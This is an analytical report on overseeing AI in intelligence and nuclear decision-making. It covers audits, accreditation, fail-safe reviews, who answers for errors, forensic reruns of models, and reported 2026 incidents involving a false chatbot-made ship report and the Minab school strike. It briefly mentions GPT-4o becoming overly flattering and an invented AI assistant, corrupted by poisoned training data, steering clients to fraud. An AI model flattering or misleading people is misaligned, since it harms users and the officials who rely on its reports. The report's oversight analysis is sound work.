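KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles came from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

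Ten officials are too few to give a rate for 300 projects. GAO asked how teams were building their systems but did not ask whether any intelligence report was right. It also can't sue for records that concern foreign intelligence activities, so an audit of finished intelligence would depend on the agencies' cooperation. GAO's most useful finding for this purpose may be that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, which *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports.

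In Britain, several bodies share this work. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, but generally not their current operations. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how agencies use intrusive powers. The commissioner's staff could check whether an agency had lawfully collected the data it put into an AI tool, but they are not responsible for judging the resulting assessment. PHIA knows most about analytic standards, but it and the Joint Intelligence Organisation both belong to the Cabinet Office.

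No single body has the access, expertise and independence to do the whole audit, so a sensible audit would divide the work. The standards office could check the full sample, and an inspector general could recheck 30 of those reports and send both sets of results to the legislative committee. Thirty reports are too few to compare rates of serious errors, but enough to show whether the standards office is overlooking lost caveats.

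### Accreditation and fail-safe reviews

Audits find errors after a report has gone out. Hughes and colleagues want British authorities to approve AI systems first, through a formal accreditation programme. A system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases and what its developers had done about them. Each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether the system suited a particular problem, using a process also accredited by the programme. PHIA would help write the requirements, and technical specialists from across government would test the systems. When the study appeared in April 2024, the British government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used.

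The second step matters because a system that translates Russian well may be unfit to judge what a tunnel is for. Several officials in the study's tabletop exercise wanted such a scheme, partly because a specialised model may have no track record. However, accreditation could lead analysts to trust a tool too much, as the West Point cadets did when they heard that theirs had been extensively tested. The certificate should therefore state which tasks the system passed and how often it failed, and it should lapse when the supplier changes the model.

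Accreditation and sampling do not show whether one rare error could pass through every safeguard and reach a president. To check for this, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, proposes a nuclear fail-safe review, in which specialists periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accident, mistake or unauthorised action could lead to a weapon being used. Since 2020, NTI has urged the United States to carry out such a review, covering dangers such as false warnings of attack. It has advised that the review be independent and draw on scientists and private companies as well as government experts.

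In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of NTI called for a new generation of these reviews that accounts for AI. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that tests can adequately validate the technology. All three assumptions may fail with AI. She also points out that developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a review team would need people from both groups.

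A review of AI use in intelligence analysis could plant one error in a filter, follow it to a mock presidential briefing, and record who had a realistic chance to stop it. This could show, for example, that four apparent safeguards all rely on the same model, though it would not give an error rate. The reviewers would have to look well beyond nuclear command systems, because an error might begin in a tool that an agency bought for routine work.

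The European Leadership Network's *global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents* add that a state can carry out a fail-safe review alone, with no treaty, negotiation or verification. This makes reviews practical for rivals who would never open their systems to each other. But without verification, other states cannot know whether a review was thorough or whether the government acted on it.

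The Senate bill contains a narrower version of the idea. It would have the intelligence community's research agency study how the community's own AI could contribute to unintended escalation, for example when analysis fails to weigh other explanations or when AI is used too hurriedly for independent checks. Researchers would simulate some of these scenarios and brief Congress on the results. The study would depend on funding, and the bill does not require the researchers to publish anything.

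### Who answers for an error

Answering for an error means having to explain it, correct it and, in some cases, accept a penalty. This is separate from how much a person or system contributed to the error, and a language model can't answer for an error even if it caused it.

Suppose a president read the fictional tunnel report, in which one source was counted as three, and ordered a strike on what turned out to be a water project. At least six parties might share responsibility.

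| Party | What the party answers for | What would show fault in the tunnel case |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Checking what time and access allow, and stating the limits of the evidence | The analyst had time to open the three reports and did not |
| Reviewer | Carrying out the checks that the role requires | The supervisor had to check the sources but checked only the format |
| Agency | Choosing, testing and monitoring the tool, and giving staff time and training | Nobody had tested whether the tool counts repeated claims separately |
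| AI supplier | Honest performance figures, and warnings of known faults and changes | The company knew of the fault and did not tell the agency |
| Commander | Seeking corroboration in proportion to the danger of acting | The commander planned the strike without asking what the three sources were |
| Political leader | The decision itself, and the deadline set for advisers | The president refused a day's delay that would have allowed a check |

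Several parties can be at fault at once, and one party's fault doesn't excuse another's. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless place primary responsibility on the organisation that produces an assessment. It must evaluate the accuracy and error rates of any AI it used, and its analysts must take the tool's limitations into account. This gives officials one place to send a complaint and prevents an agency from blaming a company whose product it chose to use.

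American law suggests the same principle without quite stating it. The main statute on AI policy for the intelligence agencies is 50 U.S.C. 3334m, which Congress passed in 2022 and last amended in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reprints the text. The statute requires the director of national intelligence to set policies on how to audit models, which documents auditors should receive, and when agencies should retrain or retire a model. The policies must also cover performance goals for suppliers' products and how contracts will enforce them. When an agency retrains or retires a model, it must have a way to track the other systems that the change affects.

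The 2025 amendments added testing standards proportionate to risk. The text gives machine translation and object detection and recognition as examples of common uses, but does not mention summarising or drafting. The amendments also extend the policies, as far as possible, to public models running on classified systems. A companion provision requires each agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys as well as the AI it builds, so an agency can't leave that work to the supplier.

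The statute calls for audits of AI models "as necessary" but sets no minimum number, and auditing models is a different task from auditing finished reports. It sets no penalty for a false report and does not specify who is responsible for one. Each agency must have a chief AI officer with lead responsibility for overseeing its AI work, but the section does not make that officer answerable for a particular mistake.

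Suppliers are also hard to hold to account in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew of. Courts may not extend this protection to language models, because the government does not usually specify how they work. Agencies should still demand the disclosure described in the third condition, since a supplier often knows about a model's faults long before its customers do.

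### Blaming people who could not have seen the error

Critics of the principle object that it blames people for errors they had no chance of catching. An analyst can't notice an intercept that a filter removed, and a supervisor can't tell from a fluent page that a model dropped the word "may". Analysts may also lack the time to catch visible errors. If an analyst receives 30 AI summaries a day and needs 20 minutes to check each against its sources, checking them all would take ten hours. Managers who assign that workload and then discipline the analyst for a missed error are using the analyst to protect themselves. Philosophers call a related problem a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

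The objection is a sound defence of individual analysts, but the principle still holds, because an organisation can answer for an error even when nobody in it deserves punishment. Employers are already legally liable for many of their employees' mistakes at work, even when the managers did nothing wrong. The agency chose the tool, was able to test it, set the analyst's workload and could have declined to use AI for that task. Only the agency can change all of those things before the next report.

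Blaming an individual then requires a stricter test, which is whether a competent analyst with the same time, training and information would probably have caught the error. Experiments with deliberately planted errors can supply evidence. If 80 per cent of analysts catch a particular kind of error under normal conditions, missing it may suggest carelessness. If only 20 per cent catch it, the agency's process is badly designed, and the agency should not claim that the analyst was the safeguard. The same test protects a commander from blame if they asked for corroboration and received three reports that nobody in the room knew came from one model.

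One practical reason to blame individuals sparingly is that frightened analysts hide mistakes that auditors need to hear about. The House version of the 2027 defence act would create a Pentagon programme to identify, track and correct AI problems, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate intelligence bill would have agencies track only those AI incidents that compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Those criteria come from computer security and fit a hacked model much better than one that omits a caveat unnoticed.

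The weakness of this reply is that an agency that accepts responsibility as a body may issue a statement, promise more training and change nothing, and secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing. A named senior official should therefore approve each AI tool for each kind of nuclear-related work, sign for the test results and explain any serious error to the inspector general and the legislature. That official could not have seen the missing intercept either, but would have known how often the filter missed such items and would have decided that the rate was acceptable.

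## Reconstructing AI's role after an event

After a false alarm or a mistaken strike, the people involved will probably disagree about how much AI mattered. Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* describes it as an unanswered question how investigators would determine who was responsible for a wrongful attack on a civilian if an algorithm had informed the choice of target. Some researchers have begun work on an answer in AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong. Their published work deals mostly with commercial software, but investigators of a nuclear crisis could combine it with methods from political science and memory research.

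Suppose an adversary's mobile missile launchers leave their garrisons. A language model summarises 60 reports on the missile force and omits an intercept that mentions a scheduled exercise. An analyst writes that the force is "likely" to be preparing an attack, and the president raises the alert level that evening. Two days later the launchers return to their garrisons. A critic says that the AI summary caused the alert, and the intelligence agency denies it.

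### Saving the evidence and building a timeline

Investigators should first stop anyone from deleting or updating the records and software involved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an AI system leaves in the order it disappears. Data in the processor's memory may vanish within a single request. The full text the model received, including its instructions and the retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless software saved it. Logs last longer, but they exist only if someone switched them on. The searchable document store changes whenever staff add or remove a file. The model itself and its training data last longest, but they usually belong to the supplier.

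In this case, the agency should copy its logs and document store within hours and ask the supplier in writing to keep the model version. Air-crash investigators work at that speed. *Fly By* (Featherston and Sterman) reports that American investigators were examining an Alaska Airlines jet less than 22 hours after a panel blew out of it.

The next step is a timeline of who read what, and when.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
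|---|---|---|
| 17:05 | The model produces the summary | Software log |
| 17:12 | The analyst opens it | Software log |
| 18:20 | The agency releases the analyst's report | Release list |
| 19:10 | The national security adviser reads the report | Briefer's notes |
| 19:30 | An ally telephones to warn that the launchers have moved | Call record |
| 20:00 | The president raises the alert level | Written order |

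Investigators should check that the clocks on different systems agree, since a ten-minute difference could reverse the order of the first two steps in an argument about influence. They also need evidence that someone read the report, because its release proves only that it was available. The ally's call matters because it gave the president a second reason for alarm.

Investigators then list every point at which AI processed the material. Here, software translated the intercepts, filtered several thousand items down to 60, counted the launchers in satellite images and wrote the summary. The ally may have used AI too, perhaps the same model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including the ordinary code that passes text between models. Without those logs, investigators might blame the model for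 omitting an intercept that the code never passed to it.

### Rerunning the tool

To rerun the summary, investigators load the recorded model version and settings and rebuild the model's full input, including the order of the 60 reports and anything the analyst typed earlier in the session. Before starting, they write down what will count as the false reading, in this case a summary that describes preparations for an attack and does not mention the exercise. Two people should rate the outputs separately.

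Suppose 30 of 200 repeats produce the false reading. The rate is 15 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval is about

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200)

or roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Three false readings in 20 repeats would also give a rate of 15 per cent, but the interval would run from about 3 to 38 per cent.

The result shows only that the tool could have made the error. If the original summary survives, investigators can see what the tool wrote and use the rerun to judge whether the omission was a rare accident or one to expect in about one in seven summaries of this kind. If the original is missing, they also need to know how often analysts omit the exercise when summarising by hand, because if the two rates are similar, they can't tell whether the tool or an analyst made the error.

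A low rate doesn't rule out the tool as a source of the error either, because an analyst who dislikes one summary can request another. If each summary has a 15 per cent chance of containing the false reading, the chance that at least one of four contains it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 per cent. An analyst who then kept the most alarming version would share responsibility for the error, so investigators should check how many versions the analyst requested.

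Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the analyst had asked, "What signs are there that the force is preparing to attack?" and investigators rerun the model with the neutral question "What is the force doing?" If the false reading appears in only 6 of 200 repeats, the original wording probably raised its rate by about 12 percentage points (interval roughly 6 to 18). Investigators can also reverse the order of the reports, or remove one that seems to have caused the false reading.

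This method is slow, but it is easier to defend than software that tries to explain a model's output from its inner workings. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, points out that researchers have not yet evaluated such explanation methods as evidence. Most of these methods need the original inputs, and nobody has measured how uncertain their results are.

### Fresh analysts and separate interviews

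To estimate how the summary affected the analysis, investigators give the file to analysts who did not work on the crisis. Half receive the file as it was, and half receive it with every AI-derived statement removed. Both versions keep the original reports. Investigators change the names, places and dates so that the analysts do not recognise the crisis and recall how it ended. If a filter chose the 60 reports, some analysts should also receive the items it rejected, because removing the summary would not undo the filter's choices.

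Suppose eight of ten analysts who see the AI statements judge an attack "likely", and three of ten who don't see them do. That suggests the summary contributed, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. A larger group would give a clearer result, but few agencies could spare many more than 20 analysts with the right knowledge. The exercise also can't show what the president would have done with a report that left out the AI statements.

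To reconstruct AI's role, investigators have to interview the people involved. They should interview each witness separately and early, before the witnesses have compared accounts or heard the results of the rerun. Each witness should describe events from memory before seeing the timeline, because otherwise they may just repeat what the documents say.

Investigators should also ask who chose the tool, who set the deadline and whether anyone had warned about omissions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, uses aviation as the model because aviation investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure.

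### Testing rival explanations

An investigator now has logs, rerun results, fresh assessments and testimony, and several explanations that each fit some of this evidence. The summary may have caused the alert, the ally's call or the satellite images alone might have been enough, or the president may have already decided for political reasons. Political scientists use process tracing to choose between explanations of a single event. They work out what evidence there would be if each explanation were true, then look for it.

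A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if an explanation is right. An explanation that fails is probably wrong, while one that passes only remains plausible. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were right. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014) traces both tests to informal Bayesian reasoning, so Bayes' rule can show how strongly each test's result counts for or against an explanation.

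One hoop test for the claim that the AI summary contributed to the alert is whether the analyst opened the summary before writing. If the claim is right, the log should almost certainly show that the analyst did. But analysts open most summaries, so the log might well show this even if the claim is wrong.

If someone in a meeting repeats an error that appears in the summary but in none of its sources, that is strong evidence that the summary influenced the meeting. Suppose every source listed 12 launchers, the summary listed 14, and the minutes of the president's meeting record an adviser saying 14. The adviser's number most likely came from the summary. Most meetings would leave no such trace, even if the summary had shaped the whole discussion.

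In the table, the investigator starts with a 50 per cent belief in the claim. The middle columns are invented estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be.

| Evidence | If the claim is right | If it is wrong | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst opened the summary first (hoop) | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| The minutes repeat the summary's mistake (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

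Investigators should write down such estimates before they look at the evidence, then check whether reasonable changes to the estimates would alter the conclusion. If a separate draft from another agency also contained the figure 14, for example, the mistake would no longer be evidence of the AI summary's influence.

The mistaken number supports a finding that AI contributed to the judgement, but a finding that AI was decisive needs different evidence. The strongest might be meeting minutes that record the president asking whether this could be an exercise, hearing that nothing suggests one, and replying that in that case the forces should go on alert. If investigators find that the president signed the alert order at 16:30, before the summary existed, the claim that AI was decisive fails a hoop test (a test that a claim must pass to remain plausible), and they can drop it.

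Much evidence is weaker than either kind. Political scientists use the term "straw in the wind" for evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle the question. For example, many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the saved text might describe the exercise as routine. That would suggest why the summary omitted it, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

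The summary and the ally's call may both have contributed, so evidence that the call did does not count against the summary unless it shows that the president had stopped paying attention to the report.

### Stating the finding

Investigators finish by stating how confident they are in each grade of influence. In this case they might write that AI was certainly present, and that they have high confidence it contributed to the judgement that an attack was likely. They might put the chance that it was decisive at roughly even, because the ally's call might have been enough on its own. They should also state what they compared the tool with, such as an analyst working by hand, and which evidence they could not obtain.

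Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show why separate levels are useful. In it, an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier can examine the model and its training data, and links the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant has only logs and documents, and reaches medium confidence about how the failure unfolded. A regulator who can see only the outputs can show that the behaviour was harmful but not what caused it. An agency that rents its model would usually be in the firm's position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their method across a set of real investigations.

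### Lost prompts, changed models and missing items

If the agency did not keep the prompt, investigators can look for copies in network records, the analyst's notes and any document the analyst pasted the exchange into. The supplier may also have a copy, but only for a limited time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers contracts under which they normally stored nothing. A model on a classified network may send nothing to its supplier.

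Some software saves only a hash of each prompt and response. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that does this by default. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a copy of a prompt found in someone's notes is genuine, but they cannot use it to recreate a lost prompt. If no copy survives, the actual question cannot be recovered, though investigators can rerun a range of plausible questions and report the range of results.

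Suppliers also retire and update models, sometimes without telling customers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" that changes when the software behind a model changes. Customers can use it to detect a change but not to recover the old system. The best protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep each version or deposit a copy with the government. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Investigators of commercial systems generally lack such a record.

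If the supplier has deleted the model and no other copy exists, investigators cannot rerun it. The best substitute is the agency's test results from before the crisis, because they show how often that version dropped caveats. Testing a successor gives weaker evidence, since the supplier may have fixed the fault or added a new one.

Even with the right model, the output can differ each time. Engineers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero so that it always picks the most probable one, but this doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, set to temperature zero, was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his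 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how busy its server is. The server processes several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks. An investigator who reruns a summary on a quiet server may therefore get a different text from the one the analyst received during a crisis, when many people were using the system.

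*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several models and processors, found that such variation hardly affected words to which a model gave a probability near 0 or 1, but mattered for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the probability of "may" falls in that middle range, small differences in hardware can affect whether the model keeps a caveat. An investigator who has the model can read those probabilities directly, which is often more informative than a single rerun.

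Recording the seed, the number that starts the random choices, helps but does not always make an output reproducible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that two commercial services for accessing models accepted seeds but still did not reproduce outputs exactly. Thinking Machines Lab made outputs reproducible by rewriting the calculations so that their results no longer depended on the number of requests, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a similar system that also works at higher temperatures.

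An agency would have to install such software before a crisis, and might not accept the delay during one. It could use the software for summaries that feed daily assessments, where a few extra seconds would rarely matter. If investigators have their own copy of the model, they can also use a recorded seed with the method in *DiFR* (2025) to check whether an output came from the model and settings that the supplier names. In tests, the method detected a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

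Without these measures, investigators have to rerun the prompt many times. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's nuclear recommendations came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer in at least one of five runs, so a single rerun could easily miss the answer that an official saw. Investigators should count only differences in meaning, because a model can express the same answer in different ways. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and all of them were correct.

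Items that a filter rejected are harder to investigate because no analyst remembers them. People should do at least part of the search through them, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* finds that AI checkers of clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. If the analysts' agency has deleted the rejected items, the agency that collected them may still have the originals. If both agencies have deleted them, investigators cannot establish what the filter removed, and should say so rather than conclude that it removed nothing important.

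### Hindsight, memory and spoken briefings

Even an honest witness may misremember AI's role. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to everyday problems and write a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and said where each idea had come from.

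For solutions they remembered, participants correctly identified the source of the idea about 92 per cent of the time when they had worked alone. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, that fell to about 38 per cent, worse than a coin toss. They also overestimated how well they had done. An analyst who rewords a chatbot's idea is doing much the same task as the participants who wrote up the chatbot's ideas. The participants were members of the public working on 40 ideas in one sitting, so an analyst might remember a single important judgement better. However, an inquiry may begin months later, when the analyst may remember less.

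Knowing how a crisis ended changes memories too. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes an experiment in which 119 people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Three to six months afterwards, 84 per cent remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. In other experiments, people who had just learned a fact overestimated how likely they would have been to know it already.

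In the example, everyone now knows that the launchers returned to base. Witnesses will tend to remember suspecting an exercise, and to underestimate how far the report persuaded them otherwise. Both errors make AI look less influential than it was, so investigators should not treat a witness's sincere denial of its influence as strong evidence.

Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias. In experiments with 547 people, telling them which of four outcomes had occurred roughly doubled how likely they thought it had been beforehand. Warning people about the bias did not help, nor did asking them to ignore the outcome. An investigator may therefore think that any competent analyst would have noticed the intercept about the exercise. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* adds that critics exaggerate how well they would have done themselves.

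The best remedy for hindsight bias is to combine written evidence from before the outcome with analysts who do not know what happened. When only memories are available, the Center for the Study of Intelligence suggests asking readers whether they would have believed the report if it had said the opposite. If the report warned of an attack and an adviser answers "no", the adviser probably already expected one, which suggests that the report changed little. The National Academies also recommend creating conditions that counter the bias, and cite a procedure by the psychologist Hal Arkes that helped physicians. These techniques reduce the error, but none can recover exactly what the president believed before reading the report if nobody recorded it.

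Spoken briefings are especially hard to reconstruct because the briefer may drop a caveat that appears on paper or add one that doesn't. Investigators cannot recover the exact words and tone without a recording, but they can compare the briefer's notes, the slides and the separate recollections of everyone in the room. If several people remember the same unusual phrase or wrong number, it may point back to one document. A government could also require briefers to make a short note immediately after each briefing.

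### Secrecy, interested parties and the adversary

Classification may keep the evidence from the people best able to judge it. The usual remedy is a small team in which everyone has clearance and at least one person understands language models. The team can publish the method, the rerun rate and its level of confidence while withholding the reports and the names of sources. Readers would still have to trust the team's account of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest that AI developers set up secure access for investigators, including on-site work with a model. This would help if the supplier refused to hand over a copy.

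Outsiders without clearance can still investigate AI's role. A guide by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises reporters to work backwards from the harm to the decisions that made it possible, noting that officials approve purchases of military technology and record them in minutes long before the technology is used. Contracts and minutes might show that an agency had bought a summarising tool. They could support a suspicion that AI was involved, but would rarely show that its output reached the president, and public evidence cannot fill that gap.

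Almost everyone with inside knowledge has an interest in what the investigation finds. An analyst may prefer to blame the tool, its supplier may blame the analyst, and leaders who bought the tool may want to clear it. Investigators still need the supplier's help, because few others understand the system. Even the supplier's explanation may be only a guess. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering, the company hypothesized that several changes had combined to cause the problem.

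Featherston and Sterman describe a similar difficulty in American air-crash investigations, where critics have questioned the investigators' independence because they rely on outside help. A supplier's engineers could provide documents and answer questions while independent specialists carry out the reruns and write the findings. Investigators should also decide on their tests in advance and let each party comment in writing on the results. These steps make it harder for anyone to influence the findings unnoticed, but they cannot restore records that an interested party has already destroyed.

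Investigators have the least access to the adversary's side of the crisis. They may never learn whether the launchers were on an exercise, were preparing an attack that the adversary called off, or had moved in response to something the other government did. Later intercepts, defectors or talks between the two governments may help, and archives may open decades later, but officials can't rely on any of these while they are still deciding whether to keep using the tool. Investigators can still establish that the model omitted the intercept, and that the omission affected the analyst's report, even if they don't know whether the intercept was true.

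## A false report on a Chinese ship and a strike on a school in 2026

In 2026, journalists uncovered two serious American military errors in work that involved AI. In the spring, a false report of nuclear cargo almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Earlier, on 28 February, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike was a conventional targeting decision unrelated to nuclear weapons, but it is relevant because military investigators examined AI's part in it, and people with inside knowledge disagree about what that part was. Most of what the public knows about either event comes from anonymous sources. The government has published neither the report on the ship nor the results of the inquiry into the strike.

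### The ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and forces prepared to intercept it. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that the analyst behind the report had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

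Some parts of this account have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN in which four sources describe the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The quoted passages do not say how many sources described how officials found the error.

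The table traces the report from start to finish, using CNN's text and a close retelling by Israel National News, *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

| Step | What CNN reported | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) | What that intelligence said, and whether anyone already suspected nuclear cargo |
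| Assessment | The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo | The tool, the prompt, the documents, the real cargo, and whether the answer contained any caveats |
| Drafting | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report | Whether it was the same tool, what the analyst changed, and how the report expressed likelihood and confidence |
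| Release | The report went out across the military | The date, the reviewer, the readers, and whether the report mentioned AI |
| Decision | Forces prepared to board the ship | Who gave the order, and what else that person had read |
| Discovery | Officials examined the report just before the operation | Who they were, what made them look, and how they learned that the claim was false |

Retellings of the story differ on how the chatbot got the secret intercepts. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed them to it. In most other versions, including the one in Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with intercepts from government files. If the analyst pasted in the documents, the analyst chose the evidence, and a saved prompt would show investigators everything the model received. If the chatbot searched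 the files itself, it must have had access to classified material, and the search could have caused the error by returning the wrong documents.

The Indian Express also credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, while CNN's text mentions only officials. The Indian Express attributes one source's two remarks to two different people, which makes the story look better supported than it is. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes the war that almost started as World War III. All of these articles rely on CNN, so they count as one source. Treating them as independent confirmation would repeat the mistake in the fictional tunnel report, where one source appeared as three.

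There has been no official account to check CNN's against. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, and Engadget also sought comment from the Defense Department for *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Three senators asked for an investigation, but their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the letter cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". One of the three, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more, but he could not have put classified confirmation in a public letter.

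The letter also says that Special Operations Command Pacific disseminated the false intelligence. The retellings of CNN's story say that the command supplied the original information, but not whether the analyst worked there. Investigators would need to know where the analyst worked, because the analyst's own command is the most likely to hold the prompts and drafts.

#### Grading AI's influence on the ship decision

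If CNN's account is right, AI contributed to the judgement that the ship carried nuclear components, since the chatbot identified the cargo and the analyst passed on its answer. The second use of AI may also have contributed. It put the claim in the form of a standard intelligence report, the kind of document that military officials trust, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian retelling. Readers might have questioned a chatbot's answer more if it had come in an email, but there is no public evidence of how they reacted to the format.

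Without the chatbot, an analyst reading the same material probably would not have prompted preparations to board the ship. CNN's account gives no other reason for intercepting it. The main doubt is whether the intelligence from Hawaii already described the cargo as possibly nuclear. If it did, the chatbot may only have removed the word "possibly", which a hurried analyst could also have done. The published evidence can't rule this out.

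The prompt would help settle the question because it would show whether the analyst had suggested a nuclear cargo to the chatbot. Investigators would also need it to rerun the query. If the analyst used a commercial service that kept prompts for only 30 days, the supplier had probably deleted its copy before CNN published its story.

Investigators should also find out how officials caught the error. They may have caught it through a routine check done before every boarding, which would be a real safeguard, or by luck, through a chance remark from someone who knew the ship. The answer also affects how many similar errors might have gone unnoticed. If officials catch 80 per cent of such reports, they miss one for every four they catch, but if they catch only 20 per cent, they miss four for every one they catch. One of CNN's sources said that this type of hallucination was not isolated in the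 intelligence community, but gave no number.

Some of CNN's sources blamed working conditions as well as the software. According to Știrile ProTV, longer-serving intelligence officials thought AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and several sources said young analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. That would be automation bias, but nobody has published the analyst's age, experience or deadline, so this explanation remains a guess.

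### The school

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, which stood on land that had been part of a military compound. The death toll varies by source. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished in September, put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published in June, estimated nearly 200 deaths, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, an early summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gave 175 to 180.

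The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

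#### From suspicion of AI to old data

People suspected almost immediately that AI was involved. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who confirmed that the military had used Claude in the opening attack, though the Pentagon had not said for what. Military Times cited a Washington Post report that software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder, Claude, running inside Palantir's targeting and command software, the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These figures made it plausible that AI had handled the Minab site, but they did not explain why anyone thought the site was military.

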